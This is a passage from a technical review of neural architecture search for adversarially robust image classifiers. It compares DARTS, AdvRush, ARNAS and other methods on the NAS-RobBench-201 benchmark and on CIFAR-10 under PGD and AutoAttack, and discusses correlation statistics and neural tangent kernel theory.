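The same failure may explain some of the poor adversarial searches by Mok and colleagues. These searches filled cells with pooling and skip connections, much as the clean searches by Zela and colleagues did, so the adversarial loss may not have been the cause. Ou and colleagues found few skip connections in the 40 networks whose operations they counted, but these were the best networks from each run, so any collapsed ones would have been left out.

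### Random search against DARTS and AdvRush

The strongest evidence against differentiable search comes from NAS-RobBench-201, which Wu, Liu and colleagues present in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*. They adversarially trained every distinct architecture in a small search space, so they could look up the quality of any network that a search returned. Some of their results on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD at 8/255, are:

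| Search | Information it uses | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust network in the benchmark | – | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| Local search | PGD accuracy of trained networks | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | PGD accuracy of trained networks | 78.9% | 47.8% |
| Random search | PGD accuracy of trained networks | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | score of an untrained network | 76.6% | 47.1% |
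| NASI | score of an untrained network | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | supernet | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS, first-order | supernet | 33.2% | 21.3% |

Random search beats AdvRush by 14 points under attack and DARTS by 26. The best network with the zero operation on four of a cell's six edges still has 53.2% clean accuracy and 31.9% under PGD, well above the network DARTS found. Wu and colleagues don't list the operations DARTS chose, but its low accuracies would fit a cell with few or no convolutions.

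The comparison favours random search in one respect, because each run looks up 150 networks that have already had full adversarial training and keeps the best. The figures are averages over 100 runs. Training one network takes about 1.8 GPU hours, based on the computing time that Wu and colleagues report, so a run without the benchmark would take about 11 GPU days, far more than DARTS needs. But NASWOT and two other training-free methods do as well as random search without training any networks during the search, so a small computing budget can't explain the result.

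The choice of objective cannot explain the failure of differentiable search either. Local search using only clean accuracy still found a network with 79.6% clean accuracy and 47.8% accuracy under PGD. A search that reliably found accurate networks in this space would therefore have found robust ones as well.

Wu and colleagues ran only the first-order version of DARTS. Defenders of differentiable search can object to this, but that version was only slightly worse than the full method in the original DARTS experiments. It matters more that Wu and colleagues did not try early stopping or the other stabilised variants, because early stopping removed much of the damage in the search spaces of Zela and colleagues.

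Another reply is that AdvRush was built for a different search space, that of DARTS, where its network had about 53% accuracy under PGD-20 in two sets of experiments. NAS-RobBench-201 has fewer candidate operations and uses ordinary convolutions instead of separable ones, so AdvRush's penalty weight and 50-epoch warm-up may not suit it. DSARA would lose more by moving to this benchmark, which repeats a single cell design and so does not allow a different cell in the last stage.

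These replies are reasonable, so we can't conclude that DSARA or ARNAS would do as badly. But they also imply that success in one search space is little evidence of success in another. In the DARTS space, nobody can look up the best network or the result of a long random search, so a good final network there is weaker evidence for the search method than it seems. Anyone proposing a new differentiable method could test it on NAS-RobBench-201 with little computation beyond the search itself.

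### RobNet: testing single networks inside a shared one

A search can also avoid the mixture and test one network at a time. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues) does this with RobNet. Each of the 14 edges in the RobNet cell may have a separable convolution, a skip connection, both or neither, which gives $4^{14}$, or about 270 million, possible cells.

For each training batch, they switched on a random selection of operations, attacked the resulting sub-network with PGD, and updated only the weights it used. The attack therefore targeted a network that the search could return, whereas DSARA attacks a blend of operations. After this training, they drew 1,000 random sub-networks and fine-tuned each for three epochs. The sub-networks' accuracy under PGD then averaged 50.3%. Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy substantially, so testing a sub-network with only the shared weights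 underestimates the robust accuracy it can reach.

Sub-networks with more of the possible operations switched on were more robust. Guo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the 300 most robust sub-networks from the 300 least robust, using only a list of the operations present. It classified 98.7% of its training examples correctly, and almost all of its weights were positive. They conclude that dense connections improve robustness.

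Size probably explains part of this effect, because every added convolution adds parameters. To control for size, they compared sub-networks with similar numbers of convolutions. In the small and medium groups, robustness rose with the share of convolutions on edges between neighbouring nodes, but the large group showed no obvious pattern. The arrangement of operations therefore seems to matter most when a network has limited capacity.

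RobNet still depends on shared weights to rank networks, since three epochs of fine-tuning fall short of full adversarial training. Guo and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that shared weights rank networks in nearly the same order as separate training does.

### NADAR and ABanditNAS

NADAR keeps a differentiable search but limits the harm it can do by searching only for a branch to add to an accurate backbone network. Ou and colleagues describe its aim as the largest possible gain in robustness for the smallest loss of accuracy. Even if the search fills the branch with skip connections, the backbone keeps its capacity. The limit on the combined network's clean loss is a second safeguard. However, restricting the search to the branch means it can't improve the backbone itself.

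ABanditNAS gradually eliminates operations that are unlikely to make the network robust. Its "anti-bandit" algorithm differs from an ordinary bandit algorithm, which divides its trials among options with uncertain payoffs and usually concentrates on the most promising. Elimination shrinks a search space quickly. In a cell with 14 edges and eight candidates per edge, dropping one candidate from each edge leaves $(7/8)^{14}$, or about 15%, of the designs. Once an edge has only one candidate, there is no mixture left to discretise.

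ABanditNAS also uses a different set of candidate operations from DARTS. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) lists them as denoising blocks, convolutions, Gabor filters (which respond to stripes and edges of a given direction) and operations without weights. However, the quality of the elimination depends on the test used, and the robustness of the ABanditNAS network mostly disappears under AutoAttack.

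### Evolutionary search and learned predictors

An evolutionary search keeps and alters the best networks in a population, so it needs a score for each network but no gradient with respect to the architecture. It can also keep every network that no other dominates, so it needs no weight between clean and robust accuracy, an advantage that *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* stresses. It can therefore return several compromises for the user to choose from, whereas DSARA has to settle on one during the search.

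Liu, Cheng and Jin adversarially trained a supernet and then evolved a population of 100 networks for three days. To save time, they scored each candidate with weights inherited from the supernet on a fifth of the validation images, using FGSM instead of PGD. They added a third objective, the network's combined error as estimated by a small model from a description of the architecture. They trained this predictor on 200 networks that they had scored on all the validation images.

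The searches with two kinds of predictor returned 91 and 43 candidates. A fuller check reduced each set to eight, and Liu, Cheng and Jin adversarially trained all 16 from scratch and reported results for six. Clean accuracy ranged from 85.1% to 86.0% and PGD-20 accuracy from 52.1% to 53.1%, compared with 83.9% and 51.9% for ResNet-18. The most accurate of the six was also the least robust, which is consistent with a trade-off. But each range spans only about one point, and with 10,000 test images much of that difference could be chance.

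This method needs retraining because the inherited weights are poor. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) tried to make them good enough to use directly. Its shared network contains more than $10^{19}$ sub-networks that differ in depth and layer width, or in filter size for one family. Training random sub-networks in each iteration, much as RobNet does, left most of them far less accurate and robust than a separately trained ResNet-50.

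ProARD instead adversarially trains the largest network first, then trains the smaller ones to match this teacher's outputs on clean and attacked images. Training first varies only the width (or filter size), then also the depth, and finally the number of channels inside each block. This order raised accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% compared with random sampling. Users can run a sub-network without retraining it, so they deploy the same network that the search scored.

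To choose among the sub-networks, Mousavi and colleagues measured 2,000 of them and trained a predictor for both accuracies. Its typical error on each was about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to reject weak networks but too large to rank candidates as close together as the six of Liu, Cheng and Jin.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço go further in separating architecture from training. In *NERO-Net* (2026), they evolve whole networks without a supernet or repeated cells and give every candidate ordinary training. A candidate's fitness combines its clean accuracy $C$ with $A$, the share of correctly classified images that it still gets right under FGSM:

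$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C + \beta^2 A} .$$

Early trials showed that this score can favour a network that assigns every image to one class. On CIFAR-10 such a network has $C$ = 0.1, but $A$ = 1 because an attack can't change its prediction. With $\beta$ = 1 its fitness is 0.18, slightly more than the 0.17 of a network with $C$ = 0.6 and $A$ = 0.1. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalise any network that puts more than 90% of images in one class, and they score candidates on clean accuracy alone until the population's average passes a threshold.

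After further ordinary training, the best network found by Valentim and colleagues had 93% clean accuracy and 47% under FGSM, which they take as a sign that the architecture itself is robust. The 47% is unremarkable if the perturbation budget was the usual 8/255, because Dong and colleagues measured similar FGSM accuracies for ordinarily trained networks that scored almost zero under PGD. Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because they expected stronger attacks to bring every candidate close to zero. With adversarial training, their network reached about 40% under AutoAttack, compared with 43% for ResNet-18 in the experiments of Ou and colleagues. The training recipes differ, so the gap may not be due to the architecture, but the result is no evidence that a search without adversarial training finds networks better suited to it.

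## What exhaustive benchmarks show about accuracy and robustness in one search space

A search returns at most a handful of networks, too few to show how clean and robust accuracy are related across a whole search space. If the space is small enough, researchers can train and attack every architecture in it. Two groups have done this for NAS-Bench-201, the space in which random search beat DARTS and AdvRush. One used ordinary training and the other used adversarial training.

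### Two datasets over the same 6,466 architectures

A NAS-Bench-201 network repeats a single cell with four nodes and six edges. Each edge has a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or the zero operation. The number of cells and their widths are fixed, so architectures differ only in the operations on the six edges.

Jung and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on all 6,466 distinct networks after ordinary training. Among networks with the same number of parameters, mean robust accuracy ranged from 20% to 41%, so the choice and arrangement of operations affect robustness.

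For NAS-RobBench-201, Wu and colleagues trained each of these architectures for 50 epochs against 7-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. They used three random seeds per dataset, for a total of about 58,000 trained networks and 107,000 GPU hours. They tested the networks with FGSM and PGD-20 at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255. Anyone can choose an operation for each edge and look up the results on the project page of *Robust NAS under adversarial training*.

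Accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 40% to 70% across the architectures. This range is evidently for the smaller perturbation budget, since the most robust network has 69.8% accuracy at that budget. The ten most robust architectures have a 3×3 convolution on nearly every edge and usually a skip connection on one particular edge. Architectures that rank high on one dataset tend to rank high on the other two.

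### How Spearman correlation works

Wu and colleagues compare accuracies using Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the $n$ networks on each of two measures, takes the difference $d$ between each network's two ranks, and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The following five networks are the most robust ones in the benchmark with zero, one, two, three and four zero operations in the cell. Ranks are in brackets:

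| Zero operations | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% (1) | 48.26% (1) | 0.83% (2) |
| 1 | 79.28% (2) | 47.98% (2) | 0.77% (5) |
| 2 | 78.42% (3) | 47.11% (3) | 0.80% (3) |
| 3 | 74.56% (4) | 44.42% (4) | 0.79% (4) |
| 4 | 53.20% (5) | 31.91% (5) | 1.93% (1) |

At 8/255, every network has the same rank for clean and robust accuracy, so the rank correlation is 1. At 32/255, the squared rank differences are 1, 9, 0, 0 and 16, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 26 / 120 = −0.3. The same networks classify almost no images correctly under the stronger attack, so only six images in 10,000 separate rank 2 from rank 5.

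Wu and colleagues picked these five networks to check for gradient masking. PGD was slightly stronger than the gradient-free Square Attack on four of them. On the sparsest network, Square Attack was stronger and reduced accuracy at 3/255 to 44.3%, compared with 45.3% under PGD. PGD may therefore overstate the robustness of a few very sparse networks, but not by enough to change the overall results.

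### Correlations after ordinary and adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255, clean accuracy has these correlations with robust accuracy:

| Training | Clean and FGSM accuracy | Clean and PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.322 |
| Adversarial | 0.989 | 0.985 |

When networks are adversarially trained, the architectures that do well on clean images are almost always the ones that do well under attack, but clean accuracy after ordinary training is a poor predictor of accuracy under PGD.

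Attack strength probably explains much of this contrast. Strong attacks leave ordinarily trained networks with too few correct answers to rank them, as Feng and colleagues also note. Under FGSM, a weaker attack, the correlation is high even after ordinary training.

Clean accuracy and robustness still conflict somewhat at budgets small enough for ordinary networks to keep some robustness. Jung and colleagues ran a local search, which repeatedly moves to a better architecture that differs in one operation. Choosing by FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raised accuracy under APGD at 1/255 by 4.4 points. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* also suggests some conflict. A model that combined 15 measures of each untrained network explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 65% of the variation in PGD accuracy at 1/255. If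 robust accuracy simply followed clean accuracy, it would be about as easy to predict. The gap was smaller on ImageNet16-120, at 93% against 84%.

The two datasets cover the same architectures, so Wu and colleagues could also check which results from ordinary training predict PGD accuracy after adversarial training:

| Measured after ordinary training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
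|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 |

Clean accuracy is the best predictor of robustness in this search space. Scoring candidates under FGSM after ordinary training, as searches such as NERO-Net do, would not improve on clean accuracy here if the only aim were to rank architectures for adversarial training.

Two measures of robustness can be negatively correlated, even across a search space with many poor networks. Wu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. PGD accuracy at 8/255 had a correlation of 0.989 with accuracy on images with added snow, but −0.574 with accuracy on those with altered contrast, so the architectures that resist attacks best tend to handle changes in contrast worse.

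### Searching for clean accuracy or for robust accuracy

If the two rankings nearly agree, it should matter little which accuracy guides the search. Wu and colleagues tested this by running each search that looks up trained networks with both guides, again with 150 look-ups per run. Clean accuracy comes first and PGD accuracy at 8/255 second:

| Method | Guided by clean accuracy | Guided by PGD accuracy |
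|---|---|---|
| Local search | 79.6% / 47.8% | 79.4% / 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | 79.1% / 47.6% | 78.9% / 47.8% |
| Random search | 77.9% / 47.0% | 77.1% / 47.1% |

Every search method finds networks with higher clean accuracy when guided by clean accuracy and more robust networks when guided by robustness, but the trade-off is very small. With local search, guiding by clean accuracy loses 0.3 points of robustness, and guiding by robustness loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy. Switching from random search to local search matters more than switching the guide.

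The most robust architecture in the benchmark has 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under PGD. Local search averages 79.6% clean accuracy, so the highest clean accuracy in the space must be at least that. The most robust network is therefore within a few tenths of a point of the best clean accuracy that these searches found, and the Pareto front of this space is close to a single point.

Differences this small are hard to measure. If two networks classify a tenth of the 10,000 test images differently, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues, who developed TRNAS, rechecked the benchmark and report that its best architecture has 79.6% clean accuracy and 48.1% accuracy under PGD. The discrepancy, which they attribute to random seeds, is about as large as the trade-off between the two versions of local search.

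Yang and colleagues also ran other search methods on the benchmark. SWAP, a training-free method designed for clean accuracy, found a network with 78.2% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under PGD attack. A search using the proxy of Feng and colleagues, which was designed for robustness, found one with 77.9% and 47.0%. In this space, the search designed for robustness had no visible advantage over the one designed for accuracy.

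This also limits what MGDA could achieve here. Balancing two losses helps when lowering one tends to raise the other, but choosing among the trained networks in this space involves little trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The weights still need adversarial training, because all of these accuracies come from networks trained on attacked images.

### What a correlation of 0.985 leaves open

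The weaker networks can produce most of a correlation over a whole space, and a simple calculation shows how large a trade-off among the best ones it could hide. Suppose that clean and robust accuracy rank all architectures identically, except that the order of the best fraction $f$ is completely reversed. For a large space, the formula then gives

$$\rho \approx 1 - 2f^3 .$$

If accuracy and robustness rank all architectures identically, reversing the order of the best tenth in one ranking lowers the rank correlation only to 0.998, and reversing the best fifth lowers it to 0.984. A correlation of 0.985 is therefore compatible with a perfect trade-off between accuracy and robustness among nearly a fifth of the architectures, as long as the two rankings agree on the rest.

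The correlation across all architectures is also compatible with close agreement among the best ones. If the two accuracies followed a joint normal distribution, their correlation within the tenth of architectures with the highest clean accuracy would still be roughly 0.9. Wu and colleagues don't report the actual correlation for this group, but the results they released for every architecture are enough to compute it. Their plot of the two rankings shows good agreement among the weaker architectures and visible differences among the stronger ones, which they take as a reason to search for robust accuracy directly.

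The search results rule out the extreme case, a complete reversal, which would have put the architectures with the highest clean accuracy near the bottom of the reversed group. The best of 150 random architectures should, on average, be worse than only about 0.7% of the space. Random search guided by PGD found networks with an average robust accuracy of 47.1%, so roughly the best 1% of architectures lie above 47.1%. Local search guided only by clean accuracy reached 47.8%, which places the architectures with the highest clean accuracy among the most robust 1% or so. The order within that small group could still be close to random, but its networks differ by only about a point of robust accuracy.

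Network size may explain much of the agreement between the two accuracies. The best architectures use 3×3 convolutions almost everywhere, and a 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution of the same width. After adversarial training, larger networks usually do better on both measures, as the wide residual network did compared with ResNet-18 in the TRADES experiments. Correlations among networks with equal FLOPs would show whether good arrangements of operations also help both accuracies, but Wu and colleagues report none.

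### A small space and a short training run

NAS-Bench-201 leaves out the design choices with the strongest evidence behind them. It uses one cell design with fixed widths and depth, so it can't be used to test whether the changes in DSARA raise the upper bounds on accuracy and robustness in a search space. It shows only that a single network can come close to both upper bounds in one fixed space.

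There is much less data for the DARTS space. Feng and colleagues built Tiny-RobustBench, a collection of adversarially trained networks. According to Yang and colleagues, it contains 223 architectures drawn at random from that space. Yang and colleagues plot some of these networks, and their robust accuracy ranges only from about 38% to 43%. Few of them are bad enough to raise the correlation between clean and robust accuracy the way the poor architectures in NAS-Bench-201 do. That correlation could easily be lower in the DARTS space even if its best networks behaved like the best ones in NAS-Bench-201.

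Training in NAS-RobBench-201 is also short, at 50 epochs, compared with the 200 that Ou and colleagues use for their final networks. The most robust network in NAS-RobBench-201 has a clean accuracy below 82%, while *VanillaBench* lists 82% to 94% for published robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

Longer training could change the rankings, as it did when Huang, Wang and colleagues compared their wide DARTS network with a narrowed version. The narrowed network had lower clean accuracy than the wide one at the best point in training but higher clean accuracy at the end, and its lead in accuracy under PGD-20 grew from 0.8 to 2.9 points. Larger networks can overfit the attacked training images more, and 50 epochs may be too few to reveal this overfitting. If overfitting hurts robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, a benchmark with longer training would probably find a weaker correlation between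 the two.

The high correlation also holds only for a fixed training recipe, since training any of these architectures against a smaller perturbation budget could still raise its clean accuracy and lower its robustness.

### Kernels for clean and robust error

Wu and colleagues also offer a theory of how an architecture affects both kinds of error. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. For a network $f$ with a single output, the kernel is

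$$k(x_i, x_j) = \nabla_\omega f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\omega f(x_j),$$

computed at the random initial weights in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A step on image $x_j$ moves the weights along $\nabla_\omega f(x_j)$, so the output on $x_i$ changes in proportion to $k(x_i,x_j)$.

The kernel values for all pairs of the $N$ training images form a matrix $K$. With a squared loss and very small steps, the vector of errors changes at the rate

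$$\frac{d(f-y)}{dt} = -K(f-y).$$

The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so patterns of labels that lie along small eigenvalues are slow to learn. Take two images with

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network treats these images as nearly alike. The eigenvalue is 1.9 for changing both outputs in the same direction and 0.1 for changing them in opposite directions, so the network learns 19 times more slowly when the images have different labels than when they have the same label.

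The quantity $y^\top K^{-1} y$ expresses how badly the labels fit the kernel. It is about 1.05 for the labels (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). For ordinary training, the bound on the share of clean test images that a network with $L$ layers gets wrong is, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level, proportional to

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}} .$$

A good architecture is therefore one whose kernel separates images with different labels.

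Wu and colleagues extend this result to training that gives weight $1-\beta$ to the clean loss and $\beta$ to the adversarial loss. Leaving aside the size of each loss gradient, a training step then moves the weights along a mixture of two gradients, $(1-\beta)\nabla_\omega f(x) + \beta\nabla_\omega f(\hat x)$, where $\hat x$ is the attacked version of $x$. Multiplying two such mixtures gives the kernel for clean error:

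$$K_{\text{all}} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar K + \bar K^\top\big) + \beta^2 \hat K .$$

The clean kernel $K$ compares clean images with each other, $\bar K$ compares clean images with attacked ones, and the robust kernel $\hat K$ compares attacked images with each other. The bound on clean error has the same form as before, with $K_{\text{all}}$ in place of $K$.

The kernel for robust error follows the same pattern, except that attacked images replace the clean ones and images attacked twice replace those attacked once. The second attack starts from the result of the first, so the total perturbation can exceed the original budget.

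The proof can treat an attack on an image as a change to the weights. The first layer multiplies the image by a matrix $W_1$, so changing the image has the same effect on the output as a suitable change to $W_1$. If the attack is small, the changed weights stay close to the originals, and the existing theory for clean images still applies.

The two extreme values of $\beta$ are the most informative:

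| Training | Kernel in the bound on clean error | Kernel in the bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (β = 0) | clean images | attacked images |
| Adversarial (β = 1) | attacked images | twice-attacked images |

After adversarial training, both bounds depend only on attacked images. An architecture whose kernel keeps attacked images of different classes apart lowers the first bound, and probably the second too if one more attack doesn't change that separation much. After ordinary training, the bound on clean error doesn't involve attacks, so an architecture can have a low bound without resisting them. This fits the higher correlation after adversarial training, although the actual errors need not rise and fall together just because their upper bounds are related.

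### What the linear regime leaves out

The theory assumes layers so wide that each weight hardly moves during training. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and the kernel stays the same throughout. In networks of ordinary width, the weights move much further, and the early layers learn which features of an image to respond to. A kernel computed before training cannot capture how well an architecture learns such features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this linear regime can't fully explain the success of practical networks.

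Their setting differs from the benchmark in other ways. The theorem covers classification into two classes, limits attacks by Euclidean distance and considers networks that differ in activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes. It doesn't cover cells that mix convolutions with pooling. The kernels use images from attacks on the untrained network, while adversarial training attacks the network as it changes.

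Even so, the kernels have some predictive value. Across the benchmark, accuracy after adversarial training correlated notably better with scores based on attacked images than with scores based on clean images. Kernels built from FGSM images generally did better than those built from PGD images. The benefit for search was modest. KNAS, a training-free method that Wu and colleagues ran with PGD images, found a network with 76.7% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under PGD, about the same as random search.

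Feng and colleagues find that the smallest eigenvalue of the clean kernel is positively related to clean accuracy but negatively related to robust accuracy, and they build their proxy on this opposition. This is hard to reconcile with NAS-RobBench-201, where the clean and robust rankings have a correlation of 0.985. At that level, a quantity that has a zero or negative correlation with one ranking can have a correlation of at most 0.17 with the other, so the opposition could only be weak. It could be stronger among networks with ordinary training, whose clean and PGD accuracies are much less closely related, but a proxy for robust search has to predict accuracy after adversarial training.

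## How the networks found by search perform under attack

The DARTS and ARNAS search spaces are far too large to train every network in them, so comparisons cover a few finished networks. The results depend heavily on the attacks, baselines and training used.

### ARNAS and its rivals on CIFAR-10

Ou and colleagues compare ARNAS with earlier networks after adversarial training against 7-step PGD. All attacks use a budget of 8/255:

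| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.09% | 45.86% | 43.22% | 11.2 million | 38 million |
| DARTS | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% | 3.3 million | 547 million |
| AdvRush | 85.59% | 52.76% | 49.28% | 4.2 million | 669 million |
| NADAR | 86.23% | 53.43% | 50.44% | 4.4 million | 700 million |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 90.64% | 50.51% | 16.03% | 5.2 million | 794 million |
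| ARNAS | 85.92% | 55.87% | 52.66% | 4.5 million | 1.27 billion |

ARNAS is the most robust network in the comparison. Its lead of 2.2 points over NADAR under AutoAttack is about three standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent. NADAR's clean accuracy is 0.3 points higher than that of ARNAS, but this difference could easily be chance. The results in the DSARA paper include three networks with higher clean accuracy than the paper's own: NADAR, ABanditNAS-10 and, by 0.03 points, the hand-designed DenseNet-121. Ou and colleagues nevertheless write in the paper that their network has the highest accuracy both on clean data and under attack.

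ARNAS needs about twice the FLOPs of AdvRush and DARTS because its early stages are wider. It may still need fewer FLOPs than NADAR, whose listed figures look too low. NADAR adds cells to a fixed network whose accuracies match those of the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues. Such a network alone has about 46 million parameters, so the 4.4 million listed for NADAR probably covers only the added cells.

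### ABanditNAS-10 under stronger attacks

How good ABanditNAS-10 looks depends almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack | ABanditNAS-10 | ARNAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.64% | 85.92% |
| FGSM | 81.31% | 62.45% |
| PGD-20 | 50.51% | 55.87% |
| PGD with 100 steps | 45.73% | 55.43% |
| APGD on the cross-entropy loss | 29.31% | 54.84% |
| AutoAttack | 16.03% | 52.66% |

How robust ABanditNAS-10 appears depends on the attack. Under FGSM, it is 19 points more accurate than ARNAS, and its clean accuracy is also higher, so these two results alone suggest no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But it is level with DARTS under PGD-20 and 27 points less accurate than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

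For at least 16% of the test images, 100-step PGD failed to find an adversarial example within the budget, but APGD found one. Both attacks climb the same loss using the same kind of gradient, and they differ mainly in that APGD adjusts its step size. The other three attacks in AutoAttack lower accuracy by another 13 points. ARNAS loses only 3.2 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its robustness on CIFAR-10.

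Ou and colleagues conclude that ABanditNAS-10 "is not actually trained to be robust", which would mean the problem lies in its weights. The architecture could also contribute, since its candidate operations include denoising blocks and Gabor filters, which may make gradients less useful to an attacker. Retraining the same architecture and running AutoAttack again would help separate these explanations.

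### Attacks made on another network

An attacker who cannot see inside a network can alter images to fool a different network, then try them on the first. Ou and colleagues tested four networks this way with PGD-20. Each row below gives the accuracy of one network, and each column gives the network used to make the altered images. WRN-34-R was trained with 500,000 extra images, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

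| Network tested | Images made on WRN-34-R | Images made on ABanditNAS-10 | Images made on AdvRush | Images made on ARNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R | 64.8% | 84.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 69.6% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| AdvRush | 69.0% | 77.6% | 52.8% | 64.7% |
| ARNAS | 70.0% | 78.4% | 66.8% | 55.9% |

ARNAS correctly classifies 66.8% of the adversarial images made by attacking AdvRush, while AdvRush correctly classifies 64.7% of those made by attacking ARNAS. ARNAS also leads under direct attack, by a larger margin. Ou and colleagues write that ARNAS always has the highest accuracy apart from WRN-34-R, but ABanditNAS-10 is two percentage points more accurate than ARNAS on the images made by attacking AdvRush.

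The ARNAS paper also argues that these results prove ARNAS does not benefit from gradient masking, because the attacks never use its gradients. But ABanditNAS-10 would pass the same test. It correctly classifies 68% to 70% of the adversarial images made on other networks, well above its accuracy under direct PGD, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 16%. Attacks made on other networks can expose masking when they do more damage than direct attacks, but they prove very little when they do less. ARNAS's results under AutoAttack are much better evidence that it does not benefit from masking.

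### The ResNet-18 baseline

The table lists ResNet-18 at 38 million FLOPs, a fifteenth of the figure for DARTS, although ResNet-18 has three times as many parameters. That number is close to what the version of ResNet-18 designed for ImageNet would need for a CIFAR-10 image. This version takes about 1.82 billion FLOPs for a 224-by-224-pixel image, and a CIFAR-10 image has 49 times fewer pixels, which gives about 37 million.

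The ImageNet version first halves the image's height and width twice. On a 32×32 image, this leaves 8×8 feature maps in the first stage and a single position in the last, so very little spatial detail remains. The usual CIFAR version skips this shrinking and has 16 times as many positions in every stage. It uses about 555 million multiplications, almost the same number as DARTS.

The accuracies in that row probably belong to the CIFAR version. They match the original AdvRush experiments to two decimals, and ResNet-18 reached 95.84% clean accuracy there after ordinary training, which would be hard with such small feature maps. Most likely only the FLOPs figure is wrong. Feng and colleagues repeat that figure in their own comparison.

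The low robust accuracy has a different cause, since other groups have reached higher robust accuracy with the same network. In the comparison by Liu, Cheng and Jin, ResNet-18 had 83.9% clean accuracy and 51.9% under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues reached 50.6% with TRADES, with a clean accuracy of 81.7%. If 51.9% is used as the ResNet-18 baseline, ARNAS's lead under PGD-20 shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, and the DARTS network falls slightly behind ResNet-18.

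Part of the difference may come from weight decay. When the AdvRush experiments used stronger weight decay in the final training, robust accuracy rose from 45.86% to 47.06% for ResNet-18 and from 53.07% to 54.61% for AdvRush. The choice of checkpoint may also matter, because robust accuracy can fall late in training. It fell by almost five points for the wide DARTS network of Huang, Wang and colleagues.

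### Average results and best results

Papers on robust search usually report their best network. Ou and colleagues do so for DSARA, and Feng and colleagues call this a convention of the field. Feng and colleagues' best network, which they use in their main comparison, has 85.60% clean accuracy and 52.75% accuracy under PGD-20. When they ran the search twice and trained both networks, the averages were 82.90% and 51.98%. The best network was 2.7 points above the average on clean images but only 0.8 points above it under attack.

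Yang and colleagues repeated their TRNAS search 20 times. The resulting networks averaged 85.94% clean accuracy (standard deviation 0.53 points) and 52.96% accuracy under PGD-20 (standard deviation 0.38 points). Results from repeated searches are much stronger evidence than the result from a single network, and few other robust searches have comparable evidence.

As a rough comparison, ARNAS's PGD-20 accuracy is more than seven of these standard deviations above the TRNAS average. Luck in the search is unlikely to explain a lead that large, unless results from differentiable search vary far more than those from TRNAS. But ARNAS also has more than twice the FLOPs, and the training recipes differ.

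The smaller searched networks are about equally accurate under attack. RobNet, RACL, AdvRush, the network of Feng and colleagues and the average TRNAS network all have between 52.1% and 53.0% accuracy under PGD-20, with 550 to 800 million FLOPs. The plain DARTS network reached 53.14% when trained with stronger weight decay. At this size, searching for robust networks may therefore improve robustness no more than choosing a better setting for the final training.

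### What happens when other searched networks grow

To separate the architecture from its size, researchers can enlarge the earlier networks. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does this for AdvRush and RACL by adding cells and channels:

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
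| RACL | 32.5 million | 4.9 billion | 83.91% | 55.98% | 51.37% |
| RACL | 67.9 million | 18.8 billion | 84.82% | 56.38% | 52.23% |
| AdvRush | 67.5 million | 18.3 billion | 85.33% | 57.08% | 52.67% |
| AdvRush | 266 million | 41.8 billion | 86.11% | 56.12% | 53.38% |

The reported spreads are at most 0.2 points, so the differences under AutoAttack are probably real, but they are small. RACL gains 0.9 points from almost four times the computation, and the two searches are only 0.4 points apart at 18 billion FLOPs.

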